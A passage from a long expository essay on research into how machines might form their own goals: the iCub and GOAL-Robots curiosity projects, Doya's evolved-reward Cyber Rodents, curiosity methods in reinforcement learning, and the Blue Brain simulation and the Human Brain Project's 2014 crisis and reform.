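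The consortium planned from the start to give robots away. It set aside a quarter of the budget for a training site, extra copies of the robot and a competition for laboratories that wanted one, according to CORDIS's *A baby robot to teach and learn from*. Seven laboratories, from Ankara to Illinois, each won a complete iCub. Anyone could use the designs and software for free, and Robohub's *Making an iCub robot clever* later reported that more than 20 laboratories were working with the robot.

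This is strong evidence of outside use, because borrowing a humanoid robot takes more commitment from a laboratory than starring a project on GitHub. RobotCub probably caused this use, since few laboratories could have paid for such a robot alone. It is much less clear what the project added to the understanding of cognition, its other aim. The iCub's designers gave it no particular source of goals, so later projects had to supply one.

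### Monkeys, children and a board of buttons

IM-CLeVeR (2009–2013) studied intrinsic motivation in animals and people, then tried to reproduce it in the iCub. CORDIS's *Robot design methodology for skills acquisition* lists EU contributions to the project's seven partners totalling €5.9 million. More than €1 million went to the Swiss institution that housed Schmidhuber's laboratory, so part of the money funded researchers to continue work they had already begun.

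In *LOCEN Research Focus*, Mannella, Fiore and colleagues describe three parts of the brain on which the researchers based their model. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps detect changes that the animal has caused. The hippocampus detects new patterns and events, and the prefrontal cortex detects when events violate expectations. Peter Redgrave, who led the Sheffield group in the project, had argued that when a light flashes, the colliculus triggers a burst of dopamine too soon for the burst to reflect how good the event is. In his view, the burst is better suited to helping an animal learn which of its movements caused the flash.

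To test such ideas, the project built a "mechatronic board", a large toy with buttons, lights, sounds and boxes that opened. Children, capuchin monkeys and the iCub could all explore it. In *Exploration and learning in capuchin monkeys* (2014), Polizzi di Sorrentino, Sabbatini and colleagues divided 16 capuchins into pairs. For one monkey in each pair, the right action opened a box and lit it up. The other monkey could handle the same parts, but its boxes opened only when its partner had opened one, regardless of its own actions. Neither monkey received food at this stage.

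The monkeys that controlled the boxes spent more time at the board and handled it more. When the researchers later put food in a box, these monkeys were better at getting it out. Both groups had seen the same openings and lights, so the difference must have come from control over them. This animal experiment produced the soundest result on motivation from any of these robot projects, but it does not show which inner reward was at work. The monkeys may have liked causing the event or getting better at causing it, and the learning-progress formula fits only the second. The experiment also does not separate understanding from practice, because the monkeys in control handled the board more.

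The iCub went through a similar sequence. It explored the board without an external reward and learned which actions opened which boxes. The researchers then placed colored cards in front of two boxes to stand for rewards, and the robot opened the boxes to get them. When the researchers lowered the value of one card, the robot stopped trying to open the box behind it.

Psychologists use the same test, called devaluation, to tell a goal from a habit. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, eats its fill of that food, and then returns to the lever. If it presses less straight away, before trying the food from the lever again, it must have been pressing to get the food. The iCub passed, but its programmers had built the model to connect each action with an outcome and each outcome with its current worth, so it ought to pass. Mannella and colleagues present their models as the first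 sufficient hypotheses about how primates learn skills from intrinsic motivation and later use them for other rewards. That description is fair because the models can do this, but a brain might do it differently.

### How a robot makes a goal

GOAL-Robots studied how robots could form their own goals, a question IM-CLeVeR had left in the background. It ran from November 2016 to April 2021 with about €3.5 million from the EU and brought together research groups in Rome, Paris, Frankfurt and Darmstadt. Two of its researchers described the plan in Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016). By their definition, an agent has a goal only if it can call up the desired state when it isn't perceiving it, and if doing so influences what it attends to, does and learns. A robot driven only by novelty has no goal in this sense and wanders until something new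 happens.

The Paris group studied infants and concluded that much of their learning depends on noticing that an action reliably has a certain consequence, as the babies with the mobile did. *Goal-based Open-ended Autonomous Learning Robots*, the project's final report on CORDIS, gives the researchers' rule for robots, which is that a robot should form a goal from any state that follows its own action if the action caused a novel change. *GRAIL* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2016) describes an architecture by members of the Rome group that turns a rule of this kind into a full cycle. Suppose a robot arm with a camera is working at a table with a wooden cube on it.

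1. The arm makes a more or less random sweep and knocks the cube to the left edge. The software compares the pictures from before and after. They differ, the difference followed the robot's own movement, and no stored picture looks like the new one. The robot saves the new picture as a goal.
2. After a while it has three goals and has to pick one. It keeps a record of how often it has recently succeeded at each. For "cube at the left edge" it succeeded 2 times in 10 and then 5 times in 10, so its failure rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and its progress is 0.3. It has mastered "cube in the middle", where progress is zero. The third goal arose because somebody bumped the table just as the arm moved. The robot has never managed to repeat that, so progress is zero there too. It picks the left edge most of the time and tries the others occasionally in case something has changed.
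3. It calls up the stored picture and practices, trying variations of the movement. When the camera's view matches the picture the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Reinforcement learning makes the successful variations more likely.
4. It stores the movement together with the goal. If a user later shows it a photograph of the cube at the left edge, it finds the most similar stored goal and performs the movement that belongs to it.

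The second step applies the learning-progress formula to failures instead of prediction errors. The change matters because a robot can become very good at predicting things it can't control. It might learn exactly how a ball rolls off the table and still be unable to move the ball to a chosen spot.

GOAL-Robots tested its machines in two phases. In the first, the robot played with objects on a table without an assigned task. In the second, it had to arrange the same objects in configurations chosen by a person. Separating the phases is a good safeguard because the robot can't practice for tasks it doesn't know about. In the easiest version, the researchers told the robot where the objects were and gave it a ready-made movement with a few adjustable settings. In a harder version, it had to work out from raw camera images what and where the objects were. In the hardest, it also had to learn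 to control the joints of the arm and gripper. According to the final report, the project built robots that learned to move objects using only images and joint control.

The project had promised more than that. According to its proposal, in CORDIS's *Innovative design of future autonomous robots*, the first robots would accumulate complex skills "in a truly open-ended way", and its leaders had imagined a robot that could tidy a friend's room. The robots did generate goals that nobody had listed for them, but these all concerned the position of objects on a table. GOAL-Robots also produced about 77 publications, 23 software packages, a teddy-bear robot for autistic and other children, and an open competition with a simulated arm, which Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues describe in *REAL-2019*. Some of the work continued in a small project linked to the Human Brain Project. Together, RobotCub,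 IM-CLeVeR, GOAL-Robots and EXPLORERS received a little over €19 million, less than a twentieth of what the EU paid for the Human Brain Project.

### Rewards that evolved

In each of these projects, a programmer wrote the inner reward. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist in Japan, wanted to know how such rewards could arise. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes the goal of Doya's Cyber Rodent project as investigating "the origins of our reward and affective systems" by building machines that, like animals, must survive and reproduce.

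The Cyber Rodents were wheeled robots 22 centimeters long. They had cameras, recharged themselves from battery packs on the floor and "mated" by exchanging genes, which were lists of numbers, through an infrared port. Some did very little, and in MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent*, Doya points at one and says, "That one is lazy." Evolving real robots over hundreds of generations would have taken far too long, so the evolution ran in simulation. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya transferred the results to two real robots in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2007).

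*Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) reports the most informative experiment. Four simulated robots shared an arena 2.5 meters square with 4 to 16 batteries. Twenty individuals took turns controlling each robot, and each individual lived for 288 seconds of robot time. To reproduce, an individual had to meet another robot face to face and exchange genes, and its chance of producing offspring rose with its stored energy. Genes spread if their carriers found energy and mates, and the experiment used no separate score to select which individuals reproduced.

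Each individual had 51 genes. Five determined when it looked for a mate or a battery, four adjusted how it learned, and the other 42 shaped extra rewards, such as one for moving closer to a battery. The designers fixed the main rewards at 1 for capturing a battery and 1 for a successful mating.

The extra rewards had a form that severely limited what evolution could do with them. The genes gave every situation s a number Φ(s), perhaps a high one near a battery and a low one far away. On moving from s to the next situation s′, the robot received a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the same discount on later rewards as before. Over three situations the discounted bonuses add up to:

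[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, and over a long series of moves the last term shrinks towards zero. Whatever the robot does, its total bonus comes to about −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that bonuses of this kind leave the best course of action unchanged. They can help a robot learn more quickly how to reach batteries, which is valuable in a life of 288 seconds, but they can't make anything other than batteries and mates worth pursuing in the long run. The Cyber Rodents therefore evolved better guidance towards goals the designers had already set.

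Evolution had more freedom over priorities, and unexpectedly, the same pressures produced individuals with different ones. After 1,000 generations, some individuals, which Elfwing and Doya called foragers, always went for a battery unless they were face to face with a mate. Others, called trackers, would follow a potential mate and wait for it to turn around if the tracker had enough energy. Of 70 evolved populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 contained distinct types side by side. In the mixed population they studied most closely, the numbers settled at about one forager to three trackers. Foragers did well while they were rare because the trackers did the waiting for them.

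Doya's group later removed the fixed rewards. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let the whole reward evolve from a random start, although it had only two components, food eaten and effort spent. The agents evolved to like food. Some also evolved to find effort slightly unpleasant, while others found it strongly rewarding even though it used up their energy.

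*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators. Leaving out some fixed scaling factors, the reward for each animal was:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + w₂ × effort + w₃ × closeness of nearest prey + w₄ × closeness of nearest predator

Young animals inherited the four weights from a parent, with small random changes, and learned all their behavior from scratch. A negative w₄ in a prey animal works like fear, because it makes the sight of a predator unpleasant before the predator has done any harm. This fear came to dominate in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong one for seeing each other, and seem to have relied on staying in groups. Giving predators larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch, led to stronger fear.

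Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pits. An animal lost 10 units of energy each time it hit a pit, and needed between 20 and 30 units to reproduce. In all five runs in which the population survived, the animals evolved a liking for the sight of pits. Food tended to collect around the pits, so animals that approached them ate better, but many died there. Kanagawa and Doya concluded that active hunting may be important for the evolution of fear. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the pits also differed from predators in being less deadly, fixed in number and surrounded by food.

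### Were any of the goals new?

GOAL-Robots meets the standard of a goal that no designer wrote in, but only in a narrow sense. Nobody programmed in the goal "cube at the left edge", and a robot with a different table would have formed different goals. With three objects and a hundred places to put them, there are 970,200 arrangements the robot might discover, but all of its goals would be arrangements of objects on a table. It could not form the goal of cleaning the cube or pleasing its user, because its goals are pictures and it judges success by whether two pictures match.

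I think defenders of these projects would be partly right to call this standard unfair, since a baby's eyes, hands and inborn drives also come from outside, through evolution, and all new goals may be recombinations of something older. But children later acquire kinds of goals they didn't start with, such as keeping a promise or winning an argument. None of the robots did this, so the projects could not show how it happens.

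Goals chosen by learning progress also differ greatly from values. The robot drops each goal once it has mastered it, because it can make no more progress. A woman who cares about the small shops in her town does not stop caring about them once she is good at shopping there. Learning progress may explain how children find out what they can do, but something else has to explain why they keep caring about some of those things.

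The simulated animals do have lasting preferences, and the reward that evolution attached to dangerous pits was a real discovery. It was possible because the designers had included an adjustable weight for pits. Evolution set how much an animal liked or disliked each thing on a short list that the researchers wrote. Doya's group does not claim to have explained curiosity this way. Its page at OIST in Okinawa, *Adaptive Systems Group*, mentions curiosity as a reward with no direct link to survival and reproduction, and treats the nature of curiosity as a subject for further research.

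### Curiosity in later machine learning

Machine learning researchers became interested in curiosity mainly because many tasks give a reward too rarely for an agent to find it by chance. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb ladders and avoid a skull before scoring any points. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) rewarded agents for prediction error, but measured it only on features of the picture that helped identify the agent's own actions. This removed distractions such as leaves moving in the wind, but not noise that the agent could cause. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent in a maze learned far more slowly when it could change the channel on a television that showed random pictures.

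Some of the same researchers avoided part of this problem without measuring progress. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed network with random weights to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network does worse on unfamiliar screens, so its error measures novelty. The correct list depends only on the current screen, so it doesn't matter whether the next screen is predictable. The agent scored better than the average human player at *Montezuma's Revenge*. But *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues) found that curiosity can distract an agent from an easy task, and proposed a method that reduces curiosity when the agent doesn't need it.

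These methods draw more on Schmidhuber's work and on reinforcement learning than on the European robots. IM-CLeVeR's clearest contribution to this literature is a 2013 book on intrinsic motivation, edited by two of the project's researchers. *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still cites the book's chapter by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

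Oudeyer's group is more directly connected to current work, because its members moved on from robots to agents that set goals in language. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) described an agent in a simulated playroom that received short descriptions of what it had done and swapped words between them to make new goals. After receiving descriptions of growing animals, for example, it could form the goal of growing a plant, which nobody had mentioned. At first it tried both food and water on the plants, as it had with animals. By practising its imagined goals, it learned to use water, which the descriptions had not taught it.

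Large language models supply many more possible goals. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play the building game *Minecraft*. The model suggested a next task based on what the player already had, wrote a program to carry it out and saved the program in a library if it worked. This cycle resembles the one on the robot's table, except that the goals come from a model trained on human writing instead of from changes the agent happened to cause.

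Researchers still use the learning-progress formula for choosing among goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), from Oudeyer's group, trains a language-model agent to predict its own progress on goals it has hardly tried, since it could never practice all of them. But progress alone is a poor guide when the number of possible tasks is nearly unlimited, because an agent can always get better at some pointless variation, such as collecting seven stones instead of six. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) therefore used a language model in *OMNI* to judge which of the learnable tasks a person would find interesting.

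PILLAR-Robots, an EU project that builds on this line of research, adds a similar control. It aims to have robots set their own goals under a "purpose" that serves their designers and users, according to Adra's *PILLAR-Robots*. The AI agents that most people use in 2026 don't have to set their own goals, because a person tells them what to do.

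## Simulating brain tissue neuron by neuron: Blue Brain and the first plan of the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to start from brain tissue, whereas the robot projects had started from a behavior, such as play, and looked for a mechanism that would produce it. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once with fine glass pipettes, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, and he found even a two-cell circuit too complicated to understand. In 2005 he and IBM began the Blue Brain Project to rebuild brain tissue from its parts in a supercomputer.

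Computational neuroscientists usually choose a function, such as recognizing objects, and write a program that performs it. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reports Markram's objection that a hundred of them would write a hundred different programs. He thought a model copied from the cells themselves would avoid this problem. "If we build this brain right, it will do everything," he told Lehrer. He expected perception, memory and decisions to appear without anyone programming them, if the neurons and their connections were accurate enough.

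Markram founded the Human Brain Project and at first directed it. Its planners expected a working simulation to show how the brain computes, so that engineers could copy the principles into new kinds of computers and robots. The EU's program promised the project €1 billion, but it received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues attribute that whole sum to the EU, while Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* attributes only €406 million of it to the EU.

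### How to rebuild a piece of cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of the method. It covers the part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that responds to touch on the hind leg in two-week-old rats.

They began by recording from neurons in thin slices of this tissue and filling them with dye. Of more than 14,000 neurons, 2,052 were stained well enough for experts to sort them into 55 classes by the shape of their branches. A separate set of recordings from more than 3,900 neurons showed 11 firing patterns. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron. The researchers traced 1,009 neurons in three dimensions, repaired the branches cut during slicing, and made extra copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

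Each model neuron is a tree of short pieces called compartments, about 400 per neuron in the version that Lehrer saw. The computer keeps track of the voltage V in each one. Electric charge enters or leaves through ion channels, which are tiny pores in the cell's membrane, and also flows in from the neighboring compartments:

C × dV/dt = g₁(E₁ − V) + g₂(E₂ − V) + … + a(V_left − V) + a(V_right − V)

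The voltage rises at a rate equal to the total current flowing in divided by *C*, the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each *g* measures how far one kind of channel is open, and *E* is the voltage towards which that channel moves the compartment's voltage. The terms with *a* are the currents from the compartments on either side. A synapse adds another *g*, which rises briefly when a pulse arrives.

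Suppose the voltage is −50 millivolts and the sodium channels, which pull it towards +50 millivolts, have a conductance g of 6 nanosiemens. The difference is 100 millivolts, so the current is 6 × 100 = 600 picoamperes. If the capacitance C is 100 picofarads, the voltage rises by 6 millivolts per millisecond, or 0.15 millivolts in a computing step of 0.025 milliseconds. Sodium channels open further as the voltage rises, so the next step is larger, and the voltage soon climbs rapidly. This is the pulse, and slower potassium channels end it. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the equations for such channels in 1952 from a squid nerve fiber.

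Because nobody can count the ion channels on every branch of a neuron, a search program tried different densities of 13 kinds of channel until the model neuron fired like the recorded ones. The researchers then tested each model with stimuli that the search had not used, and kept about 40 percent of the models.

Blue Brain's researchers measured the thickness of the cortex's layers and counted the cells in real tissue to work out where to place the model neurons. They then put about 31,000 of them in a hexagonal column two millimeters high. The column had a volume of 0.29 cubic millimeters, about that of a coarse grain of sand.

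The researchers had to guess most of the connections, within tight constraints, because no connectome, or map of neurons and their connections, existed for this tissue. In the model, branches came close enough to touch at about 640 million points, far more than the number of synapses in real cortex. A program removed all but about 37 million (6 percent) of these so that the rest matched measurements such as the spacing of synapses along a fiber. No one had measured the strength of the synapses for most of the 1,941 possible pairings of cell shapes, so the researchers used averages for broad classes of neuron.

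### What the model reproduced

The researchers compared the simulation with experiments they had not used to build it. The most convincing result concerned calcium. Laboratories usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the living brain has. At that level, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts about once a second, as neurons in slices do. When the researchers lowered the simulated calcium, the neurons fired irregularly instead. They then tested this prediction by lowering the calcium around real slices, and saw the same change. The result is useful to anyone who works with slices.

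They also compared the model with living animals. To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent a pulse down 60 of the fibers that carry sensory signals. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, generally responded first, as they do in rats. Fewer neurons fell silent in the model than in the animals. In another comparison, groups of three neurons fired in sequences with consistent timing, as other researchers had observed in rats.

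Markram and colleagues emphasize that they did not tune the model's cells and synapses to get these results, but they did choose the calcium level. They ran the comparisons close to the switch between bursts and irregular firing, mostly at about 1.25 millimoles per liter, and the effects appeared only near that point. Published measurements for the living brain are mostly between 0.9 and 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. At 1.0, the sequences of three disappeared from the model. The whisker recordings came from anesthetized rats, so 1.25 may well be the right level for that comparison.

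The model was also limited because it covered only a small block of a large brain. Only a fifth of the synapses on these neurons come from other neurons in the block. The other 147 million or so come from fibers that originate elsewhere, and the simulation included only about 2 million of them, all from sensory fibers. A steady current replaced the rest. The model did not reproduce the slow alternation between active and quiet states that researchers see in living animals. It also had no blood vessels, no glia (the cells that support neurons), no chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave, and no lasting changes in its synapses.

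### From a grain of cortex to a human brain

A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons as the block. The other figures for the human brain in the table are the block's figures multiplied by the same factor.

| | Block of rat cortex | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 31,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses, including those from outside the block | 184 million | About 510 trillion |
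| Calculations per second to run in real time | About 7 × 10¹³ | About 2 × 10²⁰ |

The synapse count is a rough estimate, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses each, while many neurons in the human cortex have more than those in a rat's. Even so, it is within a factor of two of the 10¹⁵ synapses implied by *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), in which the computer engineer Steve Furber assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 inputs each.

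The computing estimate starts from Lehrer's report that a machine doing 22.8 trillion operations a second was just enough for 10,000 neurons, or about 2.3 billion operations a second per neuron. That is plausible, since if the computer updates 400 compartments per neuron 40,000 times a second, it has about 140 operations for each compartment update. Markram likewise said in his 2009 TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, that each neuron needed its own laptop.

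El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the late-2025 ranking, does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. At full efficiency, it would take nearly two minutes to simulate one second of a human brain, and about 220 years to simulate a child's first two years. In practice it would take much longer, because processors spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Foresight's forecast estimated the brain's computation at 10¹⁶ operations a second, 20,000 times fewer, because it counted what happens at each synapse and ignored the currents along the neurons' branches. The computing power needed to simulate a human brain therefore depends mainly on how much of the detail matters.

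### Why the tissue could not learn

The model could not learn from practice. Its synapses could weaken or strengthen briefly, as real ones do, but they always returned to the same strength. If the researchers had flicked the simulated whisker a thousand times and chosen one response as correct, the thousandth response would have been no better than the first.

To learn, simulated tissue needs *plasticity*, meaning lasting change in its synapses, and modelers must calibrate this change to match measurements from real synapses. Blue Brain and its partners did this in 2022 for pyramidal cells, which make up most of the cortex's neurons, according to Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. In their model, a synapse changes according to how the calcium level inside the receiving cell varies over time. A single set of parameters fitted experiments on several kinds of pyramidal cell, which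 suggests that these cells may share one rule for plasticity.

A rule like this still doesn't specify what is worth learning. The woman at the bakery could learn from the taste of the roll, but a circuit that responds only to its own activity would treat the open shop and the shut one alike. In animals, much of the signal for reward prediction errors comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and hunger depends heavily on the hypothalamus. The simulated block contained neither, and the model left out dopamine's effects on the cortex.

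The simulation also had no body and no task. In 2008, Markram expected to have a simulated whole rat brain within two years and planned to install it in a robotic rat, so that experience could shape its connections. "If the robotic rat just bumps into walls, then we've got a problem," he said. Controlling the robot would have been a much harder test than any comparison of firing patterns. But the project never produced the whole rat brain, so nobody could run the test as he had planned it.

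Even a successful robot rat would have needed simulated hunger, fear and pleasure to have any goals. Blue Brain concentrated on the cortex and closely linked regions, where the data were best, and produced no evidence about where goals come from.

### Is an accurate copy an explanation?

Computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski predicted when Blue Brain started that it was "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Grace Lindsay, also a computational neuroscientist, agreed in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* by Yong (2019) that scientists would benefit greatly from a simulated brain on which to test their ideas. But she argued that building one would require very advanced ideas about the brain, so it could hardly be a step toward understanding. None of the skeptics Yong interviewed rejected simulating parts of the brain, but all wanted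 research questions to drive the work.

A model without a function is also hard to check. Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense When We Don't Even Know the "Neural Code"?* pointed out that Blue Brain's simulations could not see, hear, remember or decide, so nobody could judge them by how well they did so. Such a model also gives its builders no basis for choosing which details to include. Markram and colleagues included 13 kinds of ion channel and left out glia, a choice that amounts to a theory of what matters in the brain, even if they never stated it as one.

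Later work suggests that much of the detail is unnecessary for some purposes. In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2020) built two models of a piece of mouse cortex with the same connections, one with detailed branching neurons and the other with each neuron reduced to a single point. The two models produced similar distributions of firing rates. Blue Brain itself helped develop Neuron_Reduce, a tool that simplifies a detailed neuron while keeping its responses nearly the same.

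Copying the cells also leaves the problem of the hundred different models. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the lobster's stomach and found that very different channels and synapses could produce almost the same rhythm. A model that fires like real tissue can therefore misrepresent how the tissue works. Markram's group reduced this risk by measuring many parts separately, but most of the synaptic strengths in the 2015 model were still estimates.

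Markram replied that the model should come before the theory. "I wanted to model the brain because we didn't understand it," he said. Building the model forces researchers to find out what they don't know, and the 2015 work gives two examples, neither of which required a theory of what the cortex is for. Earlier studies had counted between 40,000 and 80,000 neurons per cubic millimeter of rat cortex. That was too few to account for the number of synapses, so the team made a new count and found about 109,000. When they used published strengths for excitatory synapses, the simulated responses were too weak, and they concluded that the published values were about three times too low. Someone studying a single kind of synapse could easily have missed this.

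Markram was right that keeping track of data in this way improves it. For the bet on AI to succeed, perception or memory also had to emerge from the accurately modeled parts, and neither did. His favorite comparison was with physics, where he said scientists from Copernicus to Einstein had used models to make sense of the facts. But Copernicus made progress by leaving out almost everything about the planets except their positions.

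### The forecasts and the outcome

Markram's early forecasts were modest. In a May 2006 talk, he said he expected simulating a rat column, a small block of cortex with about 10,000 neurons, to take up to two more years, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. The same article quotes a speaker, apparently Markram, as saying the larger effort "may not be completed in our lifetime". His forecasts became much bolder after the first simulated column ran.

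| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | A simulated rat column in up to two years | Running by March 2008; a fuller version with 31,000 neurons published in 2015 |
| March 2008 | A whole rat brain in about two years | Not achieved; a model of part of the rat cortex with over 4 million neurons released in 2023 |
| March 2008 | A computer that talks to us in ten years | Not achieved by Blue Brain |
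| July 2009 | A human brain within ten years, and a hologram to address the TED conference | Not achieved |
| 2013 | A cellular simulation of the human brain within the Human Brain Project's ten years | Not achieved; the project's results include a map of one memory region with about 5 million neurons |

The bold forecasts may have helped to raise money. Scientific American reported that Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the Human Brain Project would have received funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Ten years after the TED talk, Markram told Yong that he had never intended the simulation to do much of anything, and described it as a place to test hypotheses without using animals. The talk had already mentioned replacing animal experiments, but his claim that the simulation was never meant to do much is hard to reconcile with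 a computer that would do "everything".

The Human Brain Project changed course after scientists protested in 2014, while Blue Brain continued with Swiss funding until the end of 2024. Blue Brain's closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, defines success as having the methods to semi-automatically build models of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. The models represent an average mouse and use simplified neurons in lesser-known regions.

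The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* gives final totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron total is about the number in a mouse brain, or one for every 1,200 in a human brain. The synapse total matches that of the project's 2019 wiring model of the mouse neocortex, which had 10 million neurons. The two totals therefore probably come from different models, and the other 60 million neurons may not have connections modeled in the same detail.

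The Swiss government paid Blue Brain to simulate rodent brain tissue in detail, and it largely did. It also left tools that others use. Its engineers helped modernize NEURON, a simulation program that Yale researchers and others had developed for decades and that many laboratories rely on. NEURON would probably have survived without them, but few other funders would have paid to adapt it to supercomputers on this scale.

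In March 2025 the Open Brain Institute (2025) announced its launch as a non-profit successor to Blue Brain. It offers Blue Brain's 18 million lines of software through online "virtual laboratories", where researchers can use the project's methods to build and simulate pieces of brain without their own supercomputer. The institute also supplies digital brains to inait, an AI company that Markram founded and that advertises "adaptive generalizable intelligence" for industry. Through inait, Markram is commercially pursuing his idea that accurate simulations of brain tissue will lead to better machines.

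## The Human Brain Project after 2014: its change of course and its research on motivation

Markram's plan for the Human Brain Project included psychology as well as simulation. When the project began in October 2013, a subproject called Cognitive Architectures was studying how people and animals perceive, remember and make decisions. Its name referred to systems in the brain, not to software designs for whole minds like those in BICA. Its leader was Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist known for his work on numbers and consciousness. Within nine months the project's leaders had decided to cut the subproject, and hundreds of scientists were threatening a boycott.

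### The cut and the open letter

The project received its money in stages. The first provided €54 million for 30 months, and in June 2014 the leaders submitted their plan for the next stage. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) described the plan as having no research on monkeys and few experiments beyond human brain imaging and atlases. The plan also dissolved the Cognitive Architectures subproject, and all 18 of its principal investigators resigned, including Dehaene. Neither writer was neutral, since Frégnac worked in the subproject and Laurent had signed the protest letter that followed.

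The leaders replied that cognition was vital but that they had to build the computing platforms first. They said cognitive research could come in through "partnering projects" and would eventually become the largest part of the project's neuroscience. This order made some sense, because laboratories need a platform before they can share data on it. But partnering projects had no guaranteed money. About half of the promised €1 billion had to come from national agencies and other funders, and scientists had to win it themselves and then get the project's approval. The cut also removed the people best placed to tell the engineers what the platforms should do.

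On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach too narrow, criticized its management and asked for a transparent review. If the review could not fix these problems, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on ordinary grants to individual scientists. They also promised not to apply for partnering projects. This was a serious threat because the project needed partners for half its budget. By September the letter had more than 750 signatures.

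Frégnac and Laurent blamed the Commission for giving nearly all the power over the project's design and management to one university and three scientists, two of them from that university. The Commission's other flagship, on the material graphene, had all its subproject leaders on its executive board and caused little controversy. At first the Commission defended the Human Brain Project's right to set its own scope but agreed to examine its management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

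### Mediation and a new call for research on cognition

In the autumn of 2014, the project's board appointed Wolfgang Marquardt as mediator, Swissinfo reported. He headed the Jülich research center in Germany, a major partner in the project, but his committee of 27 included outsiders. The committee, with two members dissenting, agreed with the critics "almost point by point", according to Theil (2015) in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*. It recommended fewer and more achievable goals, open calls for new research, and the return of cognitive neuroscience to the project. It also recommended dividing the planned brain simulation into smaller, better-defined parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

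The mediation report came out in March 2015, most likely on the 19th, the date given by Research Professional News. Pipa and colleagues date it to 15 March 2014, but the open letter that led to the mediation came out almost four months after that date. The project's call for proposals of 18 May 2015 cites the report, which confirms the later year.

Without waiting for publication, the board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee that Markram led, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A board of 22 members took over. In Science|Business's *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had signed the letter, said he thought the mediation had gone well but doubted that the project would carry out the resulting scientific recommendations.

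The project brought cognition back on a modest scale. In a guide for applicants, the Human Brain Project (2015) offered up to €2 million each to four groups of laboratories for two years of work, plus €0.9 million for coordination. The total of €8.9 million was a tenth of the EU money planned for that phase. Applicants had seven weeks to respond. The project expected them to use or supply at least two of its computing platforms and, if possible, to produce simulations, so the new research would also demonstrate the platforms.

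Katrin Amunts, who maps human brains at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. That year the project opened six platforms, for brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-like chips and robots. Amunts told Scientific American that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. Management changed several more times before 2020. In its final phase, from 2020, the project focused on combining its tools into one online service, EBRAINS.

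### What became of "Motivation, decision and reward"

One of the five main themes of Dehaene's subproject was "Motivation, decision and reward", the part of the Human Brain Project closest to the question of how goals and values form. Mathias Pessiglione, who studies motivation in Paris, probably led it. The project listed him among the leaders and principal investigators of the subproject's work packages, but did not match names to themes.

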